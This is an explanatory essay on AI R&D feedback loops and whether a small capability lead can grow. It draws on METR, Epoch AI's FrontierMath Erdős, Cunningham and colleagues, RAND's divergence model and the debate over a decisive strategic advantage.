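Small savings can compound into large ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements averaging just over 4% each made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and a budget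 of up to $10,000, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

The easy gains may be gone by then. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises a program to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot with a two-metre reach quickly strips the lower branches, then adds nothing until someone builds a taller robot.

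Some gains are also limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one, making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then slows to the pace of the step that AI cannot improve.

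### Two open problems against none

A small edge can also let one model pass a threshold that its rivals do not reach. FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Epoch AI launched in September 2026, consists of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A model had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

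The scoring gives no partial credit, so a model that finds the right argument but runs out of money before writing it in Lean scores zero. Writing the proof in Lean can be more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, from 1931, but got no credit because it spent $405, which was over the limit. A limit of $450 would have raised its score by half.

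Outside the test, too, the priority rule gives the credit to the first solver, because a problem is open only until somebody settles it.

Two successes against none are weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics. If Astra and one rival were equally able and two successes fell at random among their 136 attempts (68 each), Astra would get both 25% of the time. A model that solves 3% of such problems on average would solve none of 68 about 13% of the time.

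Astra disproved the first of its two conjectures in all six attempts and proved the second in all four, each time for less than $300, so its success was not just luck in individual runs. Chance could still have affected which conjectures were on the list, since a different 68 might have included some that only a rival could solve. Adamczewski and Bloom also report no repeated attempts by the other models. A model that could settle each of Astra's two conjectures a third of the time would have a 44% chance of missing both if it tried each once.

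More money can partly make up for a lack of capability. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more conjectures, two of them in only one of three attempts. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

Others soon added to the list. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Competing models can also reproduce some first results once people know what to ask. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved one of the ten in ordinary chats. Astra may have been first partly because OpenAI had asked it the question. Anyone can use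 a published theorem, so proving one does not by itself help the solver reach the next before its rivals.

### When does a lead feed itself?

Better AI is different if it speeds up AI research and its owner keeps it private. A minimal model shows what has to be true for the lead to grow. Let L and F be the capability scores of a leader and a follower, and let each one's progress per year be

leader: s + f·L − d·L

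follower: s + f·F − d·F + k·(L − F).

Both progress at a basic pace s, thanks to new staff and chips. The feedback f is the extra yearly progress that a developer gets from each point of capability it already has. Diminishing returns, d, work in the other direction, since each further point is harder to find. The leakage k is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or studying its products. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

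yearly change in the gap = (f − d − k) · (L − F).

The gap grows if the feedback is stronger than diminishing returns and leakage combined, stays constant if the two sides are equal, and closes if the feedback is weaker. The table shows a leader that starts one point ahead.

| Feedback f | Diminishing returns d | Leakage k | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 points |
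| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 points |

In the third row, f is greater than d, so each developer gets faster every year, but the follower catches up because ideas leak quickly. AI can therefore speed up its own development without any developer pulling away. In the last row, no ideas leak, but the gap still closes because the leader faces harder problems than the follower and gets too little help from its own AI.

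Whether a lead grows or shrinks does not depend on its initial size. Under the conditions in the first row, a lead of a tenth of a point also grows 2.7-fold in five years. It would take about 11.5 years to reach one point, which leaves plenty of time for the conditions to change.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In the minimal model, this happens when f is greater than d. To answer the question, they trace the effect of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index around the loop.

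A model that scores one point higher on the index raises its developer's effective research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled annually, so this estimate assumes that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. Data on past models suggest that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If the first point raises research effort by 15%, it leads to 15% more efficiency and about one further point, which is just enough to keep the process going.

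They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and reaching the 15% threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. At 9%, each point leads to about 0.6 more, so an extra point from, say, a larger training run would eventually grow to a little over two points and then stop growing.

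The conclusion that feedback is too weak could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a 9% gain per point would exceed it.

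An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points raised productivity by 4% each, the last eight must have raised it by 14% each, which is close to the threshold, for the total gain to be fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

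Even strong feedback might not last. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If an AI system proposes ten times as many experiments but the company can run only slightly more of them, the number it can run limits progress. A shortage of data or of people with good judgement about what to study could also limit progress. AI might also become much better at research tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program faster, without becoming much more useful to customers.

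Revenue could also create feedback, because a better model earns more money to buy more chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower. It also depends on how much business a small lead wins, which is uncertain.

### What developers report about their own research

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their own code, to asking chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that write entire files. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from it, each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared human researchers' and AI models' choices about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice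 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart discussed on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows the company's median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

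These numbers show that researchers use AI far more than they did, but are weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes. Spending is only an input to research, and eight times as much code may contain many more experiments or just longer programs. A hundredfold increase could raise a share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Choosing better 64% of the time may save months if the choices matter, or very little time if a researcher would soon have noticed her mistake. Companies also decide which figures to publish, and investors may value a company more highly if its AI seems to be improving itself.

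People can misjudge how much AI helps them, so a good test would not rely on their own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A developer could run one by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Even a large difference between the teams would not prove that the developer's lead was growing, because its rivals may benefit just as much from their own models.

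### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to two countries or groups of countries. It assumes that AI can do all the work people do and that one economy starts with better AI. It then examines whether that economy's income keeps pulling further ahead of the other's.

The model separates how good an economy's AI is from how widely the economy uses it. Let x be the leader's advantage in quality and z its advantage in use. If hardware is plentiful, then once the initial head start has ended,

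yearly change in x = β·z − a·x

yearly change in z = ρ·x − b·z.

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by generating data, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. The constants a and b are the rates at which each advantage would fade by itself as the follower catches up. When a and b are both positive, the lead grows if β·ρ is greater than a·b and disappears if β·ρ is smaller. If each advantage fades by 20% a year, a·b is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though each advantage would fade by itself.

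If a is negative, better AI directly speeds up work on even better AI, and the model always diverges when hardware is plentiful. This is Sytsma's version of an *intelligence explosion*.

A shortage of chips or electricity can stop a lead from growing, because an economy cannot use AI without the hardware to run it. In one of Sytsma's examples, the lead grows when hardware is plentiful but slowly fades when it is scarce. A shortage can also protect the lead, because the leader's higher income lets it buy more hardware than the follower. If income had twice as strong an effect on how much hardware an economy could buy in that example, the lead would grow despite the shortage.

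Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. The follower caught up in only about 21% of them, and in about half the leader became at least 100 times as rich within 20 years. But these shares depend heavily on the ranges used. Every value of a from −0.5 to 0.3 was equally likely, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion built in. These runs made up 96% of those that reached a hundredfold gap. For β and ρ, Sytsma used the full range from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow it. The results therefore show what could happen under many assumptions, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

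As in the minimal model, the length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the gap grew. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years kept the share of simulations in which the follower caught up at about 20% to 22%, but raised the share with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. Many of these head starts were also large. At a middling parameter value, a one-year head start would make the leader's technology 65% better than the follower's.

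A growing gap can also remain modest. In the simulations where the leader pulled away but did not become 100 times as rich, it was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma adds that a gap that would otherwise grow forever could level off, perhaps at a very large size, if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind.

How much a follower can do about divergence also depends on its cause. Sytsma tested a policy that restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its progress once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one.

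### Can a modest lead become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Such a lead seems most likely if one project's AI suddenly leaps ahead. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that it could also arise while AI improves gradually, and that the leading project might need only a modest head start.

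His argument depends on secrecy and on the speed of progress. A leading project can keep its discoveries private while it learns from everyone else's. A single company can guard its secrets more easily than the rest of the world can, because some of the many people and companies elsewhere will leak or sell what they know. Spying also takes time, partly because it relies on people infiltrating other organisations, so AI may not speed it up as much as it speeds up research. If rivals remain six months behind while progress accelerates from 12 points a year to 36, the gap widens from 6 points to 18.

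Critics reply that projects grow by trading with one another. A company that sells its technology can use the income to develop more, while one that keeps everything to itself soon has less money for chips, electricity and other people's inventions. Suppose nine companies each make one useful discovery a year and license it to the others, while a leader makes two and shares neither. Each of the nine can use nine new discoveries a year, while the leader has only its own two if it cannot afford licences. If the leader's technology is so productive that it does not need the others, it could have become dominant by selling products. A project with more computing power than all its rivals together would already account for a large share of the world economy, which is more plausible for a group of countries than for a company.

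Kokotajlo accepts that a project which sells nothing will eventually fall behind, but points out that investors, a rich parent company or a government can support one for years. The leader in the example could then use eleven discoveries a year by paying for the other nine and keeping its own two secret. A company can also earn income by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as the leading developers do now.

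Much of the disagreement is about what drives AI progress. If progress comes mainly from computing power, data and energy, a project needs income to keep up, so projects that sell to others have an advantage. If it comes from a small number of ideas that a company can keep secret, a leader can stay ahead with less money. The critics expect computing power, data and energy to matter more as AI becomes a larger part of the economy. Both sides consider a decisive lead more plausible for a major country than for a private company.

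A lead measured in months could also shrink as AI improves, because rivals can use their own AI to study a competitor's products and reproduce its methods. If they cut their delay from six months to two while progress triples in speed, the gap stays at 6 points. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. Repeating this estimate as research speeds up would show whether copying is keeping pace.
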